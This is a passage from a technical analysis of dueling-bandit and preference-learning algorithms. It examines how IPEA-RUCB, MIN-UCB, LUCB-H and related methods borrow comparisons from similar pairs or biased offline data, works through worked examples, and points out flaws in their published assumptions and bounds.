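5. Form related pairs by combining each member of the champion's group with each member of the opponent's. Get a weight for each of them, and file them under the pair just asked about. If the champion and the opponent are in the same group, skip this step.

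A final, optional step uses other feedback from the person to update the graph.

The fifth step doesn't help with comparisons within a group, so the system has to separate the winner from its closest rivals with direct comparisons alone. The step can also take a lot of computation, because with groups of ten, one question can have 99 related pairs, and each needs a weight.

The order of the steps is a bigger problem. Taken literally, the pseudocode records related pairs only for a pair the system has just asked about, so the system can't use related answers for a pair it has never asked about. With 100 candidates and 200 questions, that is nearly every pair. Wang and colleagues prepared the weights in advance for their experiments, mainly to save time, and a real system for many candidates should do the same. For a pair with no answers, it could then use the 20 answers about C and D at weight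 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.875 with a half-width of 0.43. That interval is still wide, but the pair would have no interval without the borrowed answers.

The pseudocode also appends the related pairs each time a pair comes up, without checking whether they are already stored. If the pair C and D is stored twice, its 20 answers count as 40, and the half-width for A and B falls from 0.32 to 0.26 without any new evidence. An implementation should overwrite the old entry instead.

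### The weight that narrows an interval

Adding a comparison from a similar pair widens the interval if w is too small, because the comparison adds as much noise to the pool as a direct one but only w times as much information about p.

To find the threshold, write S for the sum of all the weights, which equals η·n. The half-width is then proportional to √n/S. One more answer with weight w changes this to √(n + 1)/(S + w), which is smaller than before if

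w > S·(√(1 + 1/n) − 1).

When all the data so far are direct, S equals n, and the threshold is 0.41 for n = 1, 0.45 for n = 2 and 0.49 for n = 10. It approaches 0.5 as n grows, so a designer who adds single answers to a pool of direct ones can use one half as a rule of thumb. With ten direct answers, one related answer has a small effect. It narrows the interval by 4.7% if its weight is 1 and widens it by 4.9% if its weight is 0.

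The threshold is roughly η/2, so it falls once the pool contains borrowed answers, and weaker evidence can then meet it. After the 20 answers about C and D, the threshold is 0.43.

IPEA-RUCB borrows a pair's whole record at once, so the threshold for a batch is more relevant. Adding m related answers with the same weight to n direct ones narrows the interval if

w > (n/m)·(√(1 + m/n) − 1).

With ten direct answers and 20 related answers about C and D, the related answers narrow the interval only if their weight is above about 0.37. At a weight of 0.4, a single related answer would widen the interval slightly, but all 20 together narrow it. With enough related answers, almost any weight is high enough to narrow the interval. At a weight of 0.1, it takes a little over 800 of them to narrow an interval based on ten direct answers.

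### Narrower intervals and calibrated intervals

Wang and colleagues call this condition a calibration threshold and describe borrowing as a way to calibrate uncertainty, by which they mean narrowing the interval. Calibration usually means correct coverage, which the threshold does not test. The threshold depends only on the weights and the number of answers, so it would be the same if C had lost all 20 comparisons.

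Suppose A truly beats B 60% of the time, C truly beats D 70% of the time, and the system keeps w at 0.8. After 200 questions in total, including 100 about C and D with 70 answers for C, the estimate for A over B is (6 + 70)/90 = 0.84. The half-width is 0.19, compared with 0.52 for the ten direct answers alone at that point. The weight is well above the threshold and the interval is much narrower, but the interval starts at 0.65, so it misses the true value of 0.6.

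Wang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the weights do limited damage, because a related answer has less influence than a direct one and loses influence as direct answers accumulate. This is true of the width of the confidence interval but not of the estimate. A related win adds a full win to the estimate's numerator but only its weight to the denominator, so it raises the estimate more when the supposed connection is weaker. If A has won six of ten direct comparisons, one more direct win raises its estimate to 7/11, or 0.64. A related win raises it to 7/10.8, or 0.65, at weight 0.8, and to 7/10.2, or 0.69, at weight 0.2.

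The table shows the effect of changing only the weight of the 20 answers about C and D.

| Weight w | η | Augmented estimate for A over B | Half-width | Lower end | Ordinary weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.43 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

As the weight falls, the interval moves up faster than it widens. At a weight of 0.5 it no longer contains 1/2, so a system would conclude that A beats B because C and D are only loosely related to them. At 0.2 the estimate isn't a valid probability. Leaving out pairs with low weights, as Wang and colleagues recommend, saves questions and is also essential to prevent these errors.

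More direct answers reduce the error, but slowly. With 100 answers about C and D in the pool, the expected error falls to 0.1 after about 140 direct answers and to 0.05 after about 360.

### What w·p implies

Low weights cause problems because C is assumed to beat D with probability w·p. A pair unrelated to A and B should have a weight of zero and no effect, but under this assumption a weight of zero means that C never beats D. When C does win, the formula explains the win by a high value of p.

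Since p can't be above 1, C's true win rate can't be above w. If a related pair's win rate is clearly higher than its weight, the weight is wrong. C's 14 wins out of 20 are compatible with a weight of 0.8 but already cast doubt on a weight of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues describe the weight w as a conditional dependency and w·p as part of a joint distribution. This suggests that w is the chance that someone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D, which would make w·p the chance that a person holds both preferences. The algorithm, however, counts every win for C, including those from people who prefer B to A. Suppose p is 0.6, w is 0.8, and someone who prefers B to A is equally likely to choose C or D. C then beats D with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.68, not 0.48. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.85, so with enough related answers the estimate will approach 0.85 instead of 0.6. It would approach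 p only if people who prefer B to A never chose C over D.

Verma and colleagues prove coverage for feature-based confidence bounds under their assumptions, and the augmented bound has the same kind of guarantee. Wang and colleagues criticise the feature-based bounds as heuristic. The w·p rule is a model that relates pairs instead of candidates, and it can be wrong just as a Bradley–Terry model can, although Wang and colleagues present their method as free of a predefined model.

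### Swapping the two candidates

The estimates for A over B and B over A should add up to 1, but the augmented estimates can add up to more. A's estimate is 0.77, so B's should be 0.23. If the system borrows in both directions at the same weight, D's six wins over C count for B, and B's estimate is (4 + 6)/26 = 0.38. The two estimates then add up to 1.15. In general, they add up to 1/η, which is above 1 whenever any weight is below 1.

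No choice of weights solves this while keeping the assumption true. Let q be the probability that C really beats D.

- For A over B, the assumption is q = w·p, so the weight has to be q/p. This is at most 1 only if q is no higher than p.
- For B over A, it is 1 − q = w′·(1 − p), so the weight has to be (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is at most 1 only if q is no lower than p.

Both conditions hold only if q equals p, and then both weights are 1. So the assumption can be true in both directions only for pairs that are perfect substitutes, which don't need a weight. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.48, the weight of 0.8 is right for A over B, but B over A would need 1.3. If q is 0.7, A over B would need 1.17, while 0.75 is right for B over A. Borrowing only for B over A gives B an estimate of (4 + 6)/25 = 0.40 and would put A at exactly 0.60. But choosing the right direction requires knowing whether q is above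 or below p, and p is the unknown being estimated.

Zoghi and colleagues define the lower end of an interval as l(i,j) = 1 − u(j,i), where u is the upper end. Wang and colleagues define it as the estimate minus the half-width, but their proof still uses the identity. The two definitions agree for direct counts but can differ once weighted comparisons are added. In the example, the lower end for A over B is 0.45 under the second definition, while 1 − u(B,A) = 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The coverage proof relies on the same symmetry when it treats a miss for (i,j) and a miss for (j,i) as one event.

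These figures assume that the system also borrows the mirrored outcomes, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. It computes bounds for every ordered pair but stores related pairs only in the order (champion, opponent). If A has been the champion each time, the answers about C and D count only for A over B. The estimate for B over A stays at its direct value of 0.40, with an upper end of 0.88, so the two estimates add up to 1.17 instead of 1. The identity also fails here, since 1 − 0.88 is 0.12 but the lower end for A over B is 0.45. Once B has been champion against A, both directions have stored entries, possibly with different weights.

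One way to restore the symmetry is to measure every outcome from even odds, by subtracting 1/2 from each outcome, dividing the sum by η·n, and adding 1/2 back. This gives 0.5 + (20 − 15)/26 = 0.69 for A over B and 0.31 for B over A. The half-width stays at 0.32, and the same argument from Hoeffding's inequality applies. The assumption becomes q − 1/2 = w·(p − 1/2), meaning that the preference between C and D goes the same way as the one between A and B but is weaker. Unlike q = w·p, this can hold in both directions with a weight below 1. It can still be false, for example if p is 0.6 and q is 0.7, and a weight of zero still implies even odds between C and D. This also changes the published algorithm, so the published experiments don't show how well the modified version would work.

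### One answer used for many pairs

The coverage theorem also assumes that the answers in a pair's pool are independent. Using the same answer for many pairs doesn't by itself violate this, as long as the answer appears only once in each pool. For example, an answer about C and D may enter the pools of A and B, of A and another candidate in B's group, and of dozens of other pairs. The proof adds up the chances of a miss over all pairs, and this total is a valid bound on the chance of any miss even if the misses tend to happen together.

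Errors will tend to happen together. Suppose C and D are evenly matched, but C wins 14 of 20 comparisons, four more than expected. A count that high happens by chance about 6% of the time. With groups of ten, those four extra wins also count toward the estimates for up to 99 other pairs. Any of those pairs with ten direct answers and a weight of 0.8 gets an estimate that is 4/26, or 0.15, higher than if C had won ten. A lucky streak that would affect only one pair with direct counts can therefore make one whole group look better than another when counts are shared, with all the errors in the same direction. So thousands of intervals from one run give far less evidence about coverage than thousands of separate tests would.

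Independence within a pool can also fail if the same answer is recorded twice or if the weights depend on the answers. For example, someone might raise w for C and D after seeing that C won as expected. The pool would then contain mostly related answers that agree with the direct ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Another problem is that the system chooses its own questions. Kazuoki Azuma's version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences allows each question to depend on earlier answers, but the system must decide whether and how much an answer will count before the answer arrives. IPEA-RUCB doesn't meet this requirement, because it links C and D to A and B only after asking about A and B, and then counts all the answers it already has about C and D. Those answers may affect whether it ever asks about A and B. Fixing all the related pairs and weights before the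 first question removes this problem, and it also lets pairs with no answers of their own borrow answers from related pairs.

### The number of questions

The next theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns how many answers each pair needs. Δ(i) is again the winner's margin over i. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of direct and related answers for the pair (i,j) never exceeds the larger of C(δ) and

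D·ln t, where D = 4α / (w_min² · min(Δ(i)², Δ(j)²)).

Here w_min is the smallest weight in the pair's pool. For plain RUCB, Zoghi and colleagues give the same expression without w_min, and it limits only the direct answers.

The theorem describes a trade-off. A borrowed answer about C and D now counts toward the limit for A and B, but the limit grows as the smallest weight falls. Suppose k pairs are equally hard to decide and share all their answers with weight w. Without sharing, their limits add up to k times the RUCB limit. With sharing, one limit covers all k pairs, but it is 1/w² times the RUCB limit. Sharing therefore lowers the bound if k is above 1/w², which takes two pairs at a weight of 0.8, five at 0.5 and 26 at 0.2.

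The bound overstates the harm from a single weak answer. Adding one answer with weight 0.1 to the pool for A and B raises the factor 1/w_min² from 1.6 to 100, but raises the half-width only from 0.323 to 0.327. The half-width depends on the average weight, so a few weak answers in a large pool barely change it.

The proof has two gaps. It considers the last time that a pair's pool grew and argues as if the system had asked about that pair then, but the new answer may have come from a question about a related pair. If C and D are harder to tell apart than A and B, the system may keep asking about C and D long after it has stopped asking about A and B, and those answers still enter the pool for A and B. The argument can support only a limit on the size of the pool at the time of a direct question. For pairs that share all their answers, the total then depends on the hardest pair.

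The other gap comes from the identity l(i,j) = 1 − u(j,i). Plain RUCB asks about champion i and opponent j only while their interval is at least Δ(i) wide. With borrowing in both directions, the required width falls to Δ(i) − (1/η − 1). In the example, 1/η − 1 is 0.15. If the winner beats A 60% of the time, Δ(A) is 0.10 and the required width is negative, so the argument does not limit the number of questions about A and B. Direct answers raise η and eventually restore the limit, but with 20 answers about C and D in the pool, this takes more than 24 direct answers.

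Even without these gaps, the theorem is of little use for short interviews. With α = 0.51, preference gaps of 0.1 and 200 questions, the RUCB limit for one pair is about 1,080 answers, far more than the interview contains, and a weight of 0.8 raises it to about 1,690.

### The regret bound

For regret, Wang and colleagues assume that borrowing is mutual, so that if A and B use the answers about C and D, then C and D use those about A and B. The candidates then fall into G groups, which may overlap. The theorem states that regret grows at most in proportion to

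(1/w_min) · M² · log T,

where w_min is now the smallest weight anywhere and M is either the number of groups or the size of the largest group, whichever is greater. The proof splits the questions into those between groups and those within them. All pairs that connect the same two groups share one pool, so the system needs to count that pool only once.

The factor 1/w_min does not match the earlier theorem. The proof multiplies the number of pairs of groups by the largest D·ln t, where D contains 1/w_min². The next line has only 1/w_min, and nothing in the argument justifies dropping the other factor. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 states the same result. If nearly all the answers in a pool have the same weight w, then η is close to w and the number of answers needed for a given width grows as 1/w². The bound should therefore contain 1/w_min². At a weight of 0.8 the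 difference is small (1.56 instead of 1.25), but the squared factor is twice as large at 0.5 and ten times as large at 0.1.

*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) cites a lower bound of order K log T for the general problem without side information, and RUCB already reaches that rate. The theorem's M² is never below K, because there are at most M groups with at most M candidates each. For 100 candidates in ten groups of ten, M² equals K. Even with perfect weights, the theorem therefore guarantees no better growth rate than plain RUCB. It does improve on the K² log T that follows from limiting each pair separately, as Zoghi and colleagues did in 2013. Similarity may still save questions early on, when RUCB's K² term dominates, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

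## Allowing for bias in borrowed comparisons

The augmented bound assumes an exact ratio between two preference probabilities, with no margin for error. A weaker assumption is that the two probabilities differ by at most a known amount V, called the bias bound. The system can then average direct and borrowed answers without weights, as long as it widens the confidence interval by the most that the borrowed answers could have shifted its centre.

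Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, use this idea in an algorithm called MIN-UCB. They consider a company that is launching a product in a new country and has sales data from an existing market. That data may or may not be a good guide to the new market.

### The MIN-UCB rule

Suppose there are n direct answers about a pair with preference probability p, and m borrowed answers about a pair with probability q. The assumption is that q lies within V of p. The system computes two upper bounds on p:

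- direct: direct win rate + √(α · ln t / n)
- pooled: pooled win rate + √(α · ln t / (n + m)) + (m / (n + m)) · V

The rule then uses the smaller of the two bounds. The pooled win rate is the number of wins divided by the number of answers, and the borrowed share is m/(n + m). MIN-UCB learns from rewards and picks the candidate whose smaller bound is highest. This section applies the rule to comparisons only as an illustration, and Cheung and Lyu's regret guarantee does not cover that use.

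The direct bound is valid for the same reason as before. For the pooled bound, the average of all the answers has mean

p + (m / (n + m)) · (q − p).

The mean of the observed average differs from p by at most the borrowed share times V. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed average is from its mean, and the last term covers the distance from that mean to p. So each bound is above p with high probability, and when both are above p, the smaller one is too.

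Using two bounds instead of one slightly increases the chance of a miss. With α ln t at 2.35, each upper bound falls below p at most 0.9% of the time for fixed counts, so the smaller of the two does so at most 1.8% of the time. The same argument applies to lower bounds, where the system takes the larger of the two. The pooled win rates of A over B and B over A add to 1, so the augmented bound's symmetry problem doesn't arise.

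In Cheung and Lyu's setting, the borrowed data are complete before learning starts. In an interview, answers about related pairs keep arriving, so the designer should fix both V and the related pairs before the first question. If nobody can supply V, Cheung and Lyu advise setting it to infinity, which leaves only the direct bound.

### When borrowing narrows the interval

In the running example, A has won six of ten comparisons with B, and C has won 14 of 20 with D. The pooled win rate is 20/30, or 0.67. Suppose we know that p(C,D) is within 0.1 of p(A,B). The half-width of the pooled interval is then √(2.35/30) + (2/3) × 0.1 = 0.35, compared with 0.48 for the direct answers alone. The pooled interval runs from 0.32 to 1, and the direct one from 0.12 to 1.

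Borrowing narrows the interval as long as V is below a break-even value. Setting the two half-widths equal and solving for V gives

break-even V = h / (1 + √(n / (n + m))),

where h is the direct half-width. This is always between h/2 and h. A designer can therefore decide many cases without any calculation: borrowing narrows the interval if V is less than half the direct half-width, and widens it if V is more than the whole of it.

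The table keeps the 20 borrowed answers and α ln t = 2.35 fixed while the number of direct answers grows.

| Direct answers | Borrowed share | Direct half-width | Pooled half-width, V = 0 | Pooled half-width, V = 0.1 | Break-even V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.485 | 0.280 | 0.347 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.280 | 0.217 | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.157 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.045 |

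With ten direct answers, borrowing narrows the interval even if V is only roughly limited to 0.3. With 100, V has to be below 0.08. At V = 0.1, borrowing stops helping after 66 direct answers. The borrowed share keeps falling, but so does the direct half-width, and the remaining bias term soon widens the interval more than the 20 extra answers narrow it.

The system doesn't need to decide when to stop, because the rule compares the ends of the intervals rather than their widths. Suppose A has won 60 of 100 direct comparisons. The direct interval runs from 0.447 to 0.753 and the pooled one from 0.460 to 0.773. The rule takes the lower end from the pooled interval and the upper end from the direct one, giving an interval from 0.460 to 0.753, which is slightly narrower than either.

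When related pairs have different limits, the bias term is the sum of each pair's share of the pool times its own V. Adding a pair with a loose limit can therefore widen the interval. For example, adding 30 answers from a pair whose V is 0.3 doubles the pool but raises the half-width for A and B from 0.35 to 0.38.

For a pair with no direct answers, the borrowed share is 1. At V = 0.1, the 20 answers about C and D then give an estimate of 0.70 with a half-width of 0.44. More borrowed answers would reduce the half-width, but never below 0.1, because they don't measure how far q is from p.

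### If V is too small

Suppose p(A,B) is 0.6, p(C,D) is 0.7, and there are now 1,000 borrowed answers, 700 of them for C. The pooled win rate is 0.70.

- With no bias term, the pooled interval runs from 0.65 to 0.75 and misses 0.6.
- With V = 0.1, which is correct, it runs from 0.55 to 0.85.
- With V = 0.05, it starts at 0.601 and just misses.

In the last case, the direct interval still contains 0.6, but the rule keeps the smaller upper bound and the larger lower bound, and here the larger lower bound is wrong. The rule protects against a V that is too large, because it then uses the direct bounds, but not against a V that is too small.

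### How much MIN-UCB saves

The saving depends on V and on the gap Δ between the best candidate's average reward and that of the candidate in question. In Cheung and Lyu's regret bound, each borrowed observation of a worse candidate is worth

(1 − ω/Δ)² of a new one, where ω = V + (borrowed mean − current mean).

If ω is at least Δ, a borrowed observation does not replace any new ones. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and V is 0.1. If the borrowed mean is accurate, ω is 0.1 and four borrowed observations replace one new one. If the borrowed mean is 0.05 too high, it takes 16 borrowed observations to replace one new one. If it is 0.1 too low, each borrowed observation counts as much as a new one.

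Biased old data can be more useful than accurate data if they make a bad candidate look even worse, because the system then drops it sooner. But the system can't rely on this, since the direction of the bias is unknown.

Even accurate data don't improve this bound when V is as large as the gap. With V set to 0.1, the data can therefore help discard clearly worse candidates but can't help separate the best candidate from one that is 0.05 worse. Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound for policies that are given only V and have reasonable regret on every problem V allows, so no such policy could do much better.

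Under the worst-case bound, borrowing improves the growth rate only if V is well below √(K/T), where K is the number of candidates and T is the number of rounds. V therefore has to be smaller in longer runs. With 100 candidates, √(K/T) is 0.1 at 10,000 rounds and 0.01 at a million.

The experiments with MIN-UCB used four candidates with normally distributed rewards, 10,000 rounds and 10,000 old observations per candidate. With a small V, MIN-UCB had much lower regret than plain UCB, the standard algorithm that uses only new data. With a large V, it did about as well as plain UCB, while a version that always used the pooled bound did worse. Every V in these tests was a valid limit, so the tests don't show how MIN-UCB performs when V is too small.

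Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, adapt the idea to Thompson sampling. Taking the smaller of two values is unsafe there because random draws can fall below the true mean and make the best candidate look bad, so their algorithm takes the median of three numbers: a draw based on new data, a draw based on all the data and shifted up by the borrowed share times V, and the average of the new data. It had lower regret than the UCB methods in their experiments, but it also needs V.

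### Why the system can't work out V as it goes

Cheung and Lyu prove that a system can't, in general, succeed by trusting the borrowed data at first and dropping them if new observations disagree. They compare two situations with identical borrowed data but different best candidates.

Suppose there are two candidates and 10,000 rounds, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The borrowed data show candidate 1 ahead of candidate 2 by 0.1. In situation P, candidate 1 is still ahead by 0.1. In situation Q, candidate 2 has improved by 0.2 and is now ahead by 0.1.

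Plain UCB does not use the borrowed data. Up to constant factors, its regret is about ln T/Δ = 9.21/0.1 ≈ 92 in both situations. A policy that relies on the borrowed data can do much better in P, but only by rarely showing candidate 2. If it shows that candidate 25 times, for example, its regret is 2.5.

The average of 25 rewards has a standard error of 0.2, equal to the difference between P and Q. Even the best test that weights both errors equally picks the wrong situation about 31% of the time. When the policy mistakes Q for P, it keeps showing candidate 1 and loses 0.1 in nearly every round, or about 1,000 in total. Its average regret in Q is therefore around 300, more than three times that of plain UCB. Showing candidate 2 more often would avoid this, but it would also cancel the policy's reduction in regret in P.

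The general result has the same structure. Let the gap in P be T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, so that plain UCB's regret grows as T^β · ln T. If a policy reduces this by a factor of T^ε in P, it shows candidate 2 so rarely that a slightly better candidate 2 would look the same. Its regret in some situation Q is then at least of order T^(1−β), which is more than √T.

More borrowed data would not help. The result holds even if the policy is given the exact borrowed averages, because it still lacks information about how they relate to the current ones. It also holds for policies that randomize their choices.

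The result shows that, without a limit on the bias, no method can both make a large saving when the borrowed data are right and keep plain UCB's guarantee however wrong they are. A designer can still accept higher regret in situations like Q, perhaps because they are rare, and a known V may exclude Q altogether. The result concerns savings that grow as a power of T, so it doesn't rule out saving a fixed number of questions, such as 20.

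The proof is about rewards, but the same problem arises with comparisons. A system that relies on borrowed comparisons of A and B stops collecting the direct comparisons that could show the borrowed ones are misleading.

A moderate bias can do more harm than a large one. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) tests an algorithm with a phase for detecting a shift between old and new data. Its regret was highest when the bias was just large enough to detect, because a smaller bias does less harm and a larger one is easy to notice. In the same simulations, methods that simply pooled the biased data did worse than methods that ignored them.

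### Finding the best candidate: LUCB-H

*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) introduces LUCB-H, an algorithm that adapts MIN-UCB to the task of finding the best candidate with as few new observations as possible.

1. Compute a direct and a pooled interval for every candidate's average reward. The pooled one includes the borrowed share times V.
2. Keep the smaller upper end and the larger lower end.
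3. Take the two candidates with the highest upper ends.
4. If the lower end of the leader is at least as high as the upper end of the other, stop and name the leader. Otherwise, observe both once more and repeat.

If V is valid, LUCB-H names the best candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. The expected number of new observations is at most of the order of

Σ [ln(1/δ)/Δ² − m · max(0, 1 − 4ω/Δ)],

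where the sum runs over the worse candidates, and m is the number of borrowed observations of each. The first term is the cost without borrowed data. The condition for a guaranteed saving is stricter than for MIN-UCB, since ω has to be below a quarter of the gap. With accurate data and a gap of 0.2, V must be below 0.05.

Yang and colleagues tested LUCB-H on five candidates with 1,000 runs per setting. In one group of settings, the best candidate had a mean of 0.8 and the others 0.4; in the other group, the means fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. LUCB-H needed about as many observations as the version without old data when the old data favoured the wrong candidate, and far fewer when the old data were helpful. The number fell further as the amount of helpful old data grew. When the old data were helpful for only some candidates, LUCB-H saved observations on those candidates.

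The helpful data in these tests, however, understated each worse candidate's true mean by 0.2, and V was also 0.2 for these candidates in the main runs. This makes ω zero, the best case the theorem allows. With accurate data and the same V, ω would be 0.2, and the theorem would not guarantee a saving in either group because no gap is above 0.4. The experiments show that LUCB-H can exploit a favourable bias, but they do not measure how much it gains from accurate old data.

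The experiments also tested values of V that were too small. When V was 0.1 or 0.15 for the worse candidates and the true difference was 0.2, performance hardly changed. When V was too small for the best candidate as well, LUCB-H could do worse than the version without old data. Suppose the best candidate's true mean is 0.8, its old data average 0.4, and V is 0.2. With plenty of old data, its upper confidence bound falls to about 0.6, and a worse candidate can rank above it. The plots for these tests show the number of observations, not how often the algorithm named the wrong candidate. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) warns that too small a limit also makes the method trust old data too much in models with features.

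Yang and colleagues' own impossibility result is weaker than Cheung and Lyu's. The two situations in Yang and colleagues' proof have different borrowed data, so a policy could partly tell them apart before asking anything. The proof also uses an exponent that shrinks to zero along with δ, so it doesn't establish the fixed exponent in the statement.

### Borrowing from other people

The same approach works when the borrowed answers come from other people. *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies several learners, such as robots that each assist a different person with dementia. For every option, the average rewards of any two people differ by at most ε, the dissimilarity parameter, which serves the same purpose as V.

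Their algorithm, RobustAgg, doesn't count all answers equally. It gives weight λ to the person's own average and 1 − λ to the average of the others, and picks the λ that minimises the half-width. With the constants of the running example, the half-width is

√(α · ln t · (λ²/n + (1 − λ)²/m)) + (1 − λ) · V.

MIN-UCB's pooled bound is the special case λ = n/(n + m), and the direct bound is λ = 1, so the best λ is never worse than either. At V = 0.1, the gain is small. With ten direct answers, the half-width falls from 0.347 to 0.343. With 100, it is 0.152, against 0.153 for the direct answers alone, and each borrowed answer gets about a third of the weight of a direct one. Some borrowing now narrows the interval whenever V is below the direct half-width. At V = 0.1, this holds for up to 235 direct answers instead of 66.

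Unlike the dependency weight in the augmented bound, this weight also multiplies the borrowed wins, so a low weight can't raise the estimate. The system computes the weight from V and the counts, so nobody has to guess it.

The published constants are too large for direct use. RobustAgg's noise term for a person's own data is 8·√(13 · ln T / n). With ten answers and T = 200, this term is about 21, for a quantity between 0 and 1. Bringing it below 1 would take about 4,400 answers. A designer can keep the method for choosing λ but needs a smaller noise term, such as the one above.

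RobustAgg guarantees much lower regret from options that are clearly bad. If an option is more than 5ε worse than the best for at least one person, the whole group's regret from it is about what one person would have had alone, apart from a term that doesn't grow with time. For ten people, that is close to a tenth of the group's regret without sharing.

A loose ε can remove the benefit even when everyone has identical tastes. Suppose the best option leads by 0.02 for everyone, but the system knows only that ε is at most 0.1. It must allow that someone might prefer the other option, and can rule this out only by asking each person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that, in such a case, no algorithm that works for every problem with this ε can greatly improve on separate learning. They also show that an algorithm with reliable guarantees for every ε can't make much use of similarity in many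 of the cases where it exists. *Thompson Sampling for Robust Transfer in Multi-Task Bandits* (2022) cites this result to justify assuming that ε is known.

These methods use rewards, while *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) pools comparisons from people with different preferences. It uses a threshold to select people who are similar enough to the person in question. Including more people reduces the noise but risks adding bias, and a well-chosen threshold removes the bias term from the guarantee. Choosing the threshold well again depends on knowing how far apart people's preferences are.

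### Old comparisons from an imperfect rater

Systems often start from a file of comparisons made by someone other than the current user, which is called a warm start. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed limit V with a model of the rater. As in the feature models above, candidates have features and the true weights are θ. The rater's own weights are drawn from a normal distribution around θ with standard deviation 1/λ, where λ (unrelated to RobustAgg's λ) measures how well the rater knows θ. The rater's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores computed from the rater's own weights, but each score difference is multiplied by a factor β that measures how deliberate the choices are. At β = 0 the choices are random, and for very large β the rater always picks the higher score.

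The two parameters describe different errors. A low β moves every probability towards 1/2. If the user prefers A 70% of the time, a rater with the same weights but half the β would choose A 60% of the time. If β is known, the model can correct for this, whereas a bias bound would need V = 0.1 to allow for it. A low λ means the rater may want different things from the user. If two candidates differ by one unit in a single feature, β is 1 and λ is 5, the rater's score difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 around the true one. A shift of one standard deviation changes the probability by at most about 0.05, so two correspond roughly to V = 0.1.

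The warmPref-PS algorithm turns the old comparisons into a starting distribution for θ, then learns from numerical ratings by Thompson sampling. PSPL, the algorithm in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), uses comparisons for both the old data and the new feedback. In each round, it draws two plausible sets of weights, finds the best behaviour under each, and asks the rater to compare the results. In simulations of two standard control tasks, its final choices improved with more old comparisons, a higher β and a higher λ.

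Both papers also prove guarantees, but these are too optimistic. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues give a formula for the number of old comparisons needed to identify the better of two candidates. If a rater with perfect knowledge picks the better candidate 60% of the time, and nothing favours either candidate in advance, the formula gives eight comparisons as enough to be 95% sure. But a majority vote over eight such answers, with ties broken at random, is right only 71% of the time.

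The bound for PSPL has a more serious problem because it falls to zero as the file grows, even if λ stays fixed. A rater who wants the wrong thing will keep choosing it, and a larger file only records that preference more precisely. The proof counts an answer as an error only if it contradicts the rater's own scores, so it leaves out errors in the scores themselves. MIN-UCB's bias term approaches V, rather than zero, as borrowed answers accumulate.

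In practice, the system also needs known or estimated values of β and λ. Old comparisons can provide evidence about β because they show how consistent a rater is. But λ, like V, has to come from another source, because old comparisons alone can't show whether the rater wants what the current user wants.

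## Estimating similarity, weights and bias limits

So far, the dependency weight w and the bias bound V have been known. In practice, a designer has to estimate them from distances between features, from the judgement of a person or a language model, or from more comparisons. Distances and judgements are easy to get, but they can be badly wrong without visible signs. Comparisons are more reliable, but estimating w or V from them usually takes far more answers than borrowing saves.

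### Distances and cut-offs

Gower distance suits candidates whose features are a mix of numbers and categories. Each numerical feature contributes the difference between two candidates divided by the feature's range across all candidates. Each categorical feature contributes 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the average of these contributions, and the similarity is 1 minus the distance.

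Wang and colleagues use Gower distance for sushi and cars. When all features are numeric, they rescale each to run from 0 to 1 and use Euclidean (straight-line) distance. For answers written by a language model, they also use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. In every experiment, they use a cut-off of 0.85 for linking two candidates in the similarity graph.

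The 0.85 threshold means different things for different similarity measures. The cars have four features: body type, transmission, engine size and fuel. If engine size is treated as a category, two cars that differ only in engine size, 2.5 litres against 3.5, have a similarity of 0.75 and are not linked. If it is treated as a number with a range of 3.7 litres, their similarity is 0.93 and they are linked. For embeddings, a cosine similarity of 0.85 is an angle of about 32 degrees. Euclidean distance over 13 rescaled features can be as large as 3.6, so it must be converted to a similarity before it can be compared with 0.85, and Wang and colleagues don't give the conversion.

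Distances also depend on which other candidates are in the set. If prices run from 10 to 30, 10 and 20 differ by half the range. After adding a candidate that costs 110, they differ by only a tenth of it. Checking the links a cut-off produces is therefore safer than copying the cut-off from another system.

### Similar items, different preferences

A sensible distance between items can still be a poor guide to preferences. In a preference matrix for 16 types of sushi in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016), fatty tuna beats salmon 60% of the time and mildly fatty tuna beats it 62%, so a system could pool those two sets of comparisons with little harm. But plain tuna beats salmon only 47% of the time. A system that pooled the comparisons for fatty and plain tuna could wrongly conclude that people prefer plain tuna to salmon.

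Dissimilar items can also be almost equally popular. Among the ten types of sushi in *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024), the split is about 51 to 49 between tuna roll and squid, and about 52 to 48 between sea urchin and sea eel.

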